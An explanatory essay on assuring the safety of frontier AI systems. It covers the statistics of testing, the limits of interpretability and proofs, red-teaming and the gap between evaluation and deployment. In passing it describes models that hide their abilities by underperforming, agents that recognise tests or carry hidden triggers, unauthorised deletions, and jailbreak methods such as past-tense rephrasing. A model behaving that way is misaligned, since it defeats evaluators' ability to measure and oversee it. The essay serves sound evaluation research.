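# Testing and Explaining Frontier AI Systems for Safety Assurance

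## What tests, explanations and proofs can each show

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system will not cause a stated harm in a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have practised it for decades. Developers and governments now try to do the same for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers usually need the result to decide whether to release a model, and regulators to decide whether to accept the developer's grounds. Both need assurance in the sense of justified confidence that a specific safety claim holds for a given system and use.

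"This AI is safe" is too vague to be such a claim, because it names no harm and no use. A more precise one might run as follows. A storage company plans to offer its customers an agent, that is, a model that acts through tools over many steps. The agent can write to customers' files, which includes deleting them, and customers will run one million sessions with it a day. Many deletions are welcome, as when a customer asks the agent to clear out duplicates. An unauthorised deletion is one that the customer neither asked for nor approved. The company claims that at most one session in a million ends in an unauthorised deletion. If *p* is the failure rate, meaning the probability that a session chosen at random from customers' actual use ends in such a deletion, the claim is

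*p* ≤ 1/1,000,000.

At exactly that limit, the company should expect one unauthorised deletion a day on average, or about 365 a year. The claim can therefore be true even if some harm occurs. Whether that harm is acceptable depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company keeps backups.

### How developers make a frontier model

In ordinary file-management software, a programmer writes the rule for when to delete a file, and a colleague can read the rule and object to it. Nobody writes such a rule into a frontier model. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. A typical unit takes numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number, adds the results and passes on the total if it is positive:

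*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

The stored numbers *w* and *b* are the model's parameters, which stay the same for every user once training has ended. The result *a* is an activation, which the model computes afresh for every input. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

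Training sets the values of the model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems. Finally, they add tools, filters and standing instructions to make a system that people can use. The file agent is such a system, so a claim about it concerns both the model and everything the company has built around it.

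Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work through a problem before giving an answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it, whereas the activations are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret without tools. But the text is an output produced from the activations, and it can't substitute for a record of them.

An inspector would normally ask first for a design document, but none exists for a model's parameters. Engineers chose the network's general layout and the training procedure, and the procedure found the parameters. There is no complete specification either. Several developers publish documents that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave, but training only pushes the parameters towards those aims. Bengio and colleagues note that the mathematical objective used in training often captures only part of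 what developers intend. They also cite research in which people got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A written rule could have covered every tense, but training had produced a tendency to refuse certain phrasings, and no one could have looked up beforehand where that tendency stopped.

### Three kinds of evidence

Without a design to inspect, an assessor can draw on tests, explanations and proofs.

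A test runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. It examines the real system, however that system works inside, but leaves most possible inputs untried. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A session with the file agent also depends on what the customer's folders contain, which adds still more cases.

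An explanation gives the reason for what happened. Suppose the agent has deleted a file called "old_draft", and an investigator finds that it treats any file with "old" in its name as rubbish. If that is right, the investigator can predict that the agent would also delete "old_family_photos", without testing it. Explanations are useful because they let investigators predict behaviour on untested inputs. Much of the work on explanations is done in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the field's aim as evidence of trustworthiness drawn from insight into why a system behaves as it does. Predictions from an explanation depend, however, on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the output.

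A proof starts from a precise description of a system and shows by logic alone that the system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. The file agent as a whole is a poor candidate for proof, but part of the system around it may be a good one. The company could put a short program between the agent and the file store, and have it forward a delete command only if it finds a matching approval from the customer. Someone could prove that this program never forwards a delete command without a matching approval on record. The proof would cover every possible command, including those nobody has ever sent. It would not show that the approvals are genuine, or that the agent cannot destroy a file in some other way, such as overwriting it with a blank page.

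Explanations are easier to overrate than tests or proofs, because a reader can find one convincing without checking anything. Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real model responses. A riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that did not use written reasoning answered "sugar cube". It explained that sugar is white but looks dark in coffee, that the cube is kept in a high cupboard until someone crushes it, and that it stays dry until it drops into the drink. This explanation covers every line of the riddle, but the correct answer is a coffee bean.

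The justification came after the answer, so its text cannot have produced the answer, and it did not test the answer either. A reasoning model given the same riddle correctly answered coffee beans, and one reason it gave was that beans sit high on a shelf. The high shelf therefore supports the wrong answer as well as the right one and cannot help anyone choose between them. To catch the error, a reader has to check the answer against the riddle itself, where a white cube does not fit the first line.

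The law can have the same weakness. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but it sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A provider could meet the wording with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that appear to have influenced the output most. In their view, such maps give no grounds for the stronger claim that the overseer has understood what the model did.

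### Four claims from one clean record

Tests can mislead when people move from the recorded result to a claim about what it shows. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation, meaning any planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, what the evaluators measured and what claims the measurement supports. Batalis gives the example of a laboratory method that shows how much of a protein a cell contains. A researcher who finds less of the protein after a treatment may want to report that the treatment suppresses its production. The measurement does not establish this, since the cell might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster.

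The gap between what is measured and what is claimed can be much wider for AI systems. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical charity whose agent leaked no donor's details in 10,000 tests, and distinguishes four claims that someone might base on this result. The table applies those claims to 10,000 clean test sessions with the file agent.

| Claim | Wording for the file agent | Evidence it needs |
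|---|---|---|
| We saw no failure | None of the 10,000 sessions ended in an unauthorised deletion | Complete logs, and a checker able to notice such a deletion |
| The system passed the evaluation | The agent met the standard for this test | The above, plus a pass mark chosen in advance and a record of exactly which system ran |
| Failures will be rare in use | At most one customer session in a million will end in an unauthorised deletion | Far more sessions, a good match between them and customers' use, and reason to think the agent behaves alike in both |
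| Failure is impossible | The agent cannot delete a file without approval | A proof or a technical barrier that covers every input and every route to deletion |

Even the weakest of these claims can be false. For example, a checker that looks only for delete commands will miss a file that the agent overwrote. How much a pass shows also depends on what the evaluation tests, and passing 10,000 polite requests to rename pictures would show little.

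The company claims that failures will be rare in use, but 10,000 clean sessions are far from enough to show this. An agent that wrongly deletes files in one session in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted rate, would still complete 10,000 sessions without doing so more than a third of the time. Running more sessions would help, unless customers' requests differ from the test requests in ways that affect the failure rate.

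Testing can show that a behavior is rare but not that it is impossible, because there will always be inputs that nobody tried. Showing impossibility takes a different kind of evidence, usually about the software around the model. For example, an agent that has no permission to delete cannot delete anything, but an agent that is only instructed not to delete without approval still can. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* states that an instruction is text that the model takes into account when it runs, and does not remove a permission. Further training changes the model's parameters and may make deletions rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that they never happen.

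Seth and Sankarapu use the term *fragile assurance* for a safety claim that an independent party cannot reproducibly check, or that goes further than its evidence supports. A fragile claim may be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is. For example, a decision-maker may hear that a system passed 10,000 tests and conclude that the failure being tested for cannot happen.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

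A demonstrated success establishes conclusively that a model has a capability, and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do, according to Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). For example, a model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can break into that computer, even if it fails on later attempts. The task must be one that the model could not have passed by luck or by a shortcut, so a single multiple-choice answer is not enough. One success also doesn't show that the model is reliable, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

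Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The result looks the same if the evaluators worded the task badly, gave the model poor tools or allowed too few attempts. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In the first published results of one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. Another team then built better supporting software around the same model, which exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

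A model may also perform below its ability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behaviour alone cannot rule this out. The theory describes an evaluator and a model by the pairs of inputs that each can tell apart. For example, a person who cannot tell red cards from green ones must treat them alike, so an examiner who can see the difference will find the weakness by going through the pack. But a person with normal sight can call every card brown, and if the imitation is exact, their answers will be the same as a colour-blind person's. Tests can therefore expose a weakness but not a perfectly hidden ability. The result covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success. Even so, anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated with the test.

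Failed attempts to draw out a model's abilities can still be useful evidence when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators do not need to find everything the model could ever do, but they do need to be better at drawing out its abilities than the likely attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that current evaluations manage it. This standard does not help when the worry is what a model does of its own accord, since the model may use abilities that no human evaluator managed to draw out.

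The file agent can delete files because the company gave it a tool for doing so. The claim concerns how often it will delete the wrong ones. This depends partly on competence, since the agent may misread a request, and partly on what researchers call propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a model can do and propensities as what it tends to do. An agent that tends to tidy up without asking has a dangerous propensity, however well it reads requests. The failure rate counts unauthorised deletions from both causes.

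Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities, and researchers have studied them less. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that statisticians have long had models of capability that compare a subject's ability with a task's difficulty, while most measures of propensity simply average how often a tendency appears. The paper proposes a model for propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* provides test material for it. Earlier work with the model had covered only four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Research at this stage can help describe an agent's character, but it is still far from being able to estimate that a particular action has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

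### What developers cannot yet promise

In the technical challenges section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues find that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why models produce particular outputs, and often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. A model spreads information across many units, which makes it hard to tell which ones are responsible for a behaviour. The available techniques for explaining models depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

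They compare AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. They write that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They argue that testing does not make up for this, because current methods give unreliable assessments of both capabilities and propensities, and results from before release may not carry over to real use. They add that searching for risks and finding none does not show that the risks are low.

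The same finding appeared in 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* concluded that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose models. Nothing in the months after February 2026 overturned it. In July, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of nearly 200 specialists, listed problems including interpretations that assume the wrong structure and evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployments. In September, *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) still called for better tools for measuring safety.

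The storage company's claim is a quantified assurance about a specific harmful behaviour, the kind that Bengio and colleagues say developers cannot yet robustly give. Some claims of this type are harder to support, though. Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims of moderate consequence, but fail when someone has to show the absence of something internal, such as a hidden objective. The company can identify unauthorised deletions by comparing the missing files with what the customer approved, and it can count them. The difficulty is that these deletions should be extremely rare, and the company has to reach a verdict before the first customer logs in.

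## How much testing a system's outputs can establish

Before launch, the storage company can only run test sessions with its agent and count the unauthorised deletions. Suppose it draws these sessions at random from the requests and folders that customers will bring, and the agent behaves in them exactly as it will in use. Real tests fall short of this, and an agent that recognises tests or carries a hidden trigger would break the assumption completely. If the assumption holds, however, simple arithmetic gives the most that such testing can prove.

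### The limit a clean record sets

If the failure rate is *p*, one session passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent sessions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

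Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Ten thousand clean sessions are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At one million sessions a day, that would mean up to 300 unauthorised deletions a day, while the company claims one a day. To support its claim with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3 million clean sessions, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

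The 95% means that if an agent's true failure rate is above the limit, this test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test, so that probability need not be 95%.

The test can also fail good agents. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million sessions meets the claim, but it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3 million. To have a 95% chance of a clean record, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million. The company could allow for this by accepting one failure, which raises the number of sessions to about 4.7 million. It has to decide this before testing. If it first tries for 3 million clean sessions and extends the test to 4.7 million only after a single failure, it will pass an agent with a failure rate of one in a million almost 8% of the time.

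Repairs cause a similar problem. A company that finds a failure will usually retrain the agent and test again, and the old sessions no longer count because they came from a different model. Suppose it runs a fresh test on each of ten versions, all with failure rates just above the limit. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

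The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared an automated judge of unsafe responses with one author's hand scores for 200 responses. The judge caught 76% of the failures. If the storage company's checker caught the same share, a clean record would bound only the rate of failures the checker detects, and the company would need about 3.9 million sessions instead of 3 million.

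Finally, the sessions have to be sampled independently from customers' use. Running 100 requests 100 times each would produce ten thousand sessions, but they would provide much less evidence about other requests than about those 100.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered systems whose required probability of failure was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, considered similar targets. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, traces the paper to requirements that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour or per cycle.

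To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would take 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

An agent that runs in a data centre is easier to test than an aircraft because the company can run many copies at once and a session may last only minutes. The same arithmetic still limits what testing can establish. The table compares the number of test sessions needed at 95% confidence with the one million sessions a day that customers will run.

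| Failure rate to be shown | Clean sessions needed | Equivalent customer use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 8 years |

With a large testing budget, the company could therefore support its claim, provided the test sessions match customers' use. Harms that must not happen even once require much more testing. Suppose a company wants to show that a full year of use has at most a 1% chance of containing any failure. If a year contains *N* sessions, *Np* must be at most 0.01, but a test of *n* sessions without a failure shows only that *np* is at most 3. The company would need 300 years' worth of sessions without a failure.

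One way engineers have tried to reduce the testing required is with a reliability growth model, which tracks how failures become rarer as programmers find and fix faults, and extrapolates the trend. Butler and Finelli showed that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing, because they use observed failure rates to support claims about far lower ones.

Another is redundancy. Suppose the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in one session in 1,000, and a separate program that reviews deletions misses one bad deletion in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a bad deletion gets through once in a million sessions, and about 3,000 trials of each part without a failure would support its figure. But a folder confusing enough to mislead the agent may also mislead the reviewer. To find out how often they fail together, the company has to look for an event as rare as the one it wants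 to rule out, which again requires 3 million sessions. Butler and Finelli made their argument about both ordinary software and fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately programmed versions failing independently.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available method could demonstrate ultra-high dependability in a system that relies on complex software. They thought that combining testing with other evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher dependability, but not ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, but still highly recommends it at the standard's most demanding safety level.

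### When an agent can try again

The discussion so far has treated each session as independent. Some harms come from a campaign, in which an agent, or a person using one, works towards the same goal over many attempts. An agent might fail to get past the storage company's approval program a hundred times and succeed on the next try.

Evaluators often study such goals by dividing them into milestones. Phuong and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, set up the situation an agent would face at the start of each milestone and ran the agent from there ten times. On one task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed every run. The researchers calculated that a single complete trial had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success, but they gave no figure for a series of many attempts.

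Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, took up that question in October. The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. Suppose each milestone succeeds with the same small probability *p*, and the campaign consists of *B* attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task is roughly

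*Bp*⁴.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, in any of its attempts. As long as *Bp* is small, the chance is roughly

(*Bp*)⁴/24.

With progress kept, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the risk by 16. With progress lost, it only doubles the risk.

For the record of forty failures, ten at each milestone, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use 97.5% confidence, so they look for the highest *p* at which forty failures in a row still have a 2.5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives a *p* of about 0.088. They ask how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%.

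- **All progress lost after a failure.** A run of four successes can start at *B* − 3 places in the campaign, and each such run has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, about 0.00006. The total stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof, which also takes account of how failed runs use up attempts, extends this to 185.
- **All progress kept.** The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The record therefore certifies only 10 attempts.

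The same forty failures support a much stronger safety claim if an agent loses its progress after each failed attempt than if it keeps it, and the gap grows with the length of the campaign. To show that an agent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept. Many agents have memory or work in folders that persist between sessions. A developer that wipes both after each failure can support a much stronger claim with the same tests, provided that nothing else carries over.

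These figures rest on strong assumptions. The agent must pass every milestone in order, with no alternative route, and each attempt must use one unit of the budget. The evaluators must fix the number of runs in advance. The most demanding assumption is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above its level in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign, which excludes an agent that learns from its mistakes.

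It also excludes attempts that share a cause. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a hidden factor determines at the start of a campaign whether every attempt in it will succeed. If that happens in 10% of campaigns, tests from fresh starts will show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. If the attempts were independent, the agent would pass both milestones within two tries in 1% of campaigns. It actually does so in 10%, because whenever it passes one milestone it also passes the other.

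The tests cannot show whether a prepared starting point is as hard as the situation an agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that it is, which they call the transport assumption, but do not test this. They cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, who reported that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The figure of 169 attempts therefore holds only under the proof's conditions, and an evaluator who quotes it without them claims more than the proof supports.

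### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Three million sessions is a lot of testing for a single claim, and each session without a failure adds the same small amount of information. Several researchers have tried to learn more from each session by recording how close the model came to failing.

A model can respond differently to the same query each time, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability, *e*. One response shows only whether the behaviour occurred, but *e* can be any number between 0 and 1, and researchers can measure it even when it is very small.

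The method turns each *e* into a score, −log(−log *e*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory gives reason to expect that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten points and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can measure how the scores grow between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and then forecast the top 0.001%, which would normally take about 100,000 queries to observe.

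To check the forecasts, the researchers used a model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then put the queries to four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

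A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since it is the difference between one deletion a day and ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries underestimated 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments also measured a stand-in for harm, usually the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. A developer that can see the model's output probabilities can compute this easily, but it only approximates what matters, which is whether an answer would help someone make the substance.

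The forecast fails if the tail follows a different pattern beyond the sample. If one unusual folder layout in a million makes the file agent delete everything, a test set of 1,000 folders will almost certainly not contain it, and the ten riskiest folders in the set may have nothing in common with it. The straight line fitted to those ten would then miss the danger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail and that the choice of set can affect the result, since only ten points determine the line. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

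A method from September 2026 approaches a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers and so waste computing power. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts and keeps the ten that drew the longest answers. The evaluator then makes small random changes to those ten until there are 100 again, accepting only prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the ten. Each such round moves to a group that makes up a tenth of the one before. If 20 of the 100 prompts cross the danger line after three rounds, the estimate is

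0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. With direct sampling, the evaluator would expect to see a single such answer in 5,000 prompts. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, on ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and on two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The saving depends on two conditions. First, the failure must come in degrees, so that the evaluator can tell which prompts came closest to causing it. Length comes in degrees, but an unauthorised deletion either happens or doesn't, so the storage company would have to invent a measure of near misses and hope that near misses lead to actual deletions. Second, the evaluator needs a precise procedure for drawing prompts at random. Eshra and colleagues built theirs from the vocabulary of a second language model, and their estimates varied a good deal depending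 on which model they used. They therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

Repeating the same prompt shows how often a model fails on it. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt in a set 100 times at several temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature did not eliminate the failures. Broadwater treats every run as an independent trial.

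Broadwater and Broadwater then measured how many risky prompts a short test misses. They put 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, five times each, and 4,923 prompts produced no failure. When they ran the prompts 150 times each, 790 of those 4,923 failed at least once. The formula predicts this, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing five runs. The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, rising from 7.50% to 7.54%.

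The short test measured the overall failure rate well, but it missed hundreds of prompts that could fail. The storage company's claim is about the overall rate, so testing new requests is more useful to it than repeating old ones. Repeats help when the company wants to know which requests to fix, and it can focus them on the prompts most likely to fail. A program that learned from the short test picked out a tenth of the prompts with no recorded failures, and these contained a quarter of the failures the test had missed. Both experiments involved failure rates of a few per cent, so they do not show whether similar patterns hold at one in a million.

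### Searching for failures on purpose

A red team is a group, or now often an AI system, that tries to make a model fail. It tries one approach, looks at the model's response and adjusts. This makes it far better than random sampling at finding rare failures, and every failure it finds proves that the model can fail that way.

Red-teaming does not measure the probability of failure. A red team that finds a dangerous input on its fiftieth attempt has not shown a failure rate of 2%, because it was searching for such an input. For the same reason, the 3/*n* formula does not apply to 10,000 unsuccessful red-team attempts. Eshra and colleagues explain that automated red-teaming shifts the sampling towards prompts that make the model fail, so it shows where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are under any independently chosen set of prompts.

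A search that finds nothing is therefore only as informative as the searchers are skilled. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published results from a test of its classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It had offered outsiders a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 185 people spent some 3,000 hours trying over two months and none succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

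A public challenge followed in February. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model in eight days, and that one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The rules differed from those of the earlier test, and the classifiers may have too, so the challenge did not simply overturn the earlier result. Still, anyone who had concluded from 3,000 fruitless hours that no universal jailbreak would be found soon would have been wrong within weeks.

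Anthropic has since measured how much its human searchers were missing. It pays members of the public for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, and in 2026 it built an automated red-teaming system to compete with them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from its safety roadmap, reports the results in a 19 October update. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions with one of three generations of the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. The automated system matched the best human submission in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

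With automated search, the developer can find weaknesses sooner and search again whenever it changes a classifier. In 23 of 24 cases, the best attack that people had found in the earlier bounties was not the best one available. The comparison does not show that the automated system found the best one either, and a stronger system might beat it next year. The result concerns classifiers for one kind of misuse, where evaluators can compare attacks on fixed questions. It does not show that automated search would do as well at finding other failures, such as a chain of ordinary requests that leads an agent to delete the wrong files.

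The same reasoning explains why evaluations put a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling over them. A failure rate is an average over a defined set of sessions, and a random sample estimates an average well. A capability is closer to a maximum: the best result the model can achieve with any instructions, tools, training or amount of computing time. If evaluators have tried a set of methods *T* out of all possible methods *M*, then

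best result in *T* ≤ best result in *M*.

Failures within *T* do not limit the right-hand side. Drawing methods at random would not help, because nobody has a list of all methods and the best one may be extremely rare. Jones and colleagues do forecast a maximum, but only over queries from one fixed source, so their forecasts do not cover an attacker who thinks of a new kind of query.

The remaining standard is to search harder than the likely attackers do. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluations met it. Anthropic's comparison is some of the best evidence so far for claiming that a search meets this standard, because it measured a search method directly against people who were trying to win money. The claim will stop being true when attackers obtain similar tools, and Anthropic said it built the system because it could face more sophisticated attackers, including state-backed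 teams.

This kind of comparison is not possible for an ability that the model itself might conceal. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues only that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The limitations it lists for that assessment include the possibility that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

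## Whether test results carry over to real use

The arithmetic so far assumes that the storage company's test sessions match customers' use. But the company may test a different mix of requests from the one customers bring, or run the agent inside different software. The agent may fail only under a condition that arises in customers' use but not in the tests. It may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. In each case the failure rate in the tests differs from the failure rate in use, and more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the rate in the tests.

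### Ordinary differences in conditions

Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in 1 of every 100,000 sessions that involve a shared folder, and never in any other session. Its overall failure rate is then

*p* = *s* × 1/100,000,

where *s* is the share of sessions that involve a shared folder. If that share is 2% in the tests, the agent fails there in 2 sessions in 10 million, well inside the company's limit of one in a million. If the share is 40% among customers, the same agent fails in 4 sessions in a million and breaks the limit. A company that knows shared folders matter can test them separately and weight the result by their share of real use. Usually it does not know which differences matter.

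Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Part of the gap arises when a test does not measure the ability it is named for, as when a model answers multiple-choice questions through shortcuts. Some harms also appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models.

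The form of a question can change a safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on five models. Removing the answer options raised the score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It lowered the score by 9.2 points on a general-knowledge test used as a control.

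A program reads off the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judges the free-text answers, so the gap in scores reflects the whole measuring procedure. Gringras therefore does not conclude that models are safer without answer options. Gringras reports that a model scoring 90% on the bias questions with options can score 99% without them. If the pass mark for release were 95%, the test format would decide whether that model was blocked or cleared, even though the format has nothing to do with the model's users.

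The software around a model, or scaffold, can unintentionally change a test question's format. In the main part of the study, Gringras ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models, directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and merges the answers. The splitting step dropped the answer options from most of the parts, so the model treated them as open questions, and a final call turned its answers back into a choice. Measured safety fell by an average of 7.3 points with map-reduce and by less than a point with each of the other two scaffolds.

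These averages hide large changes in individual models. On the same sycophancy questions under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras therefore argues that developers should test each configuration they intend to use and should not base a release decision on a composite safety score alone. The composite in this study had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

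The benchmarks covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, so the study does not show whether tests of dangerous behaviour by agents are as sensitive to format. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

The storage company can fairly easily remove the difference in software between testing and real use by testing the finished product, with the tools, instructions and approval program that customers will get. It still has to find requests and folders like those of its customers.

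### Conditions that the tests do not contain

Suppose the agent deletes old files without asking whenever an account runs out of space. Test accounts tend to be new and nearly empty, so a full account turns up in only 1 of 100,000 test sessions. The chance that 10,000 sessions include none is

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The company has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests, however many of its customers have full accounts. If half of all customer sessions involve a full account, an agent that passed all 10,000 tests will make half a million unauthorised deletions on its first day. The company would need about 300,000 test sessions for a 95% chance of including even one full account. The upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure still holds for sessions like the tests, but it does not limit the failure rate among customers.

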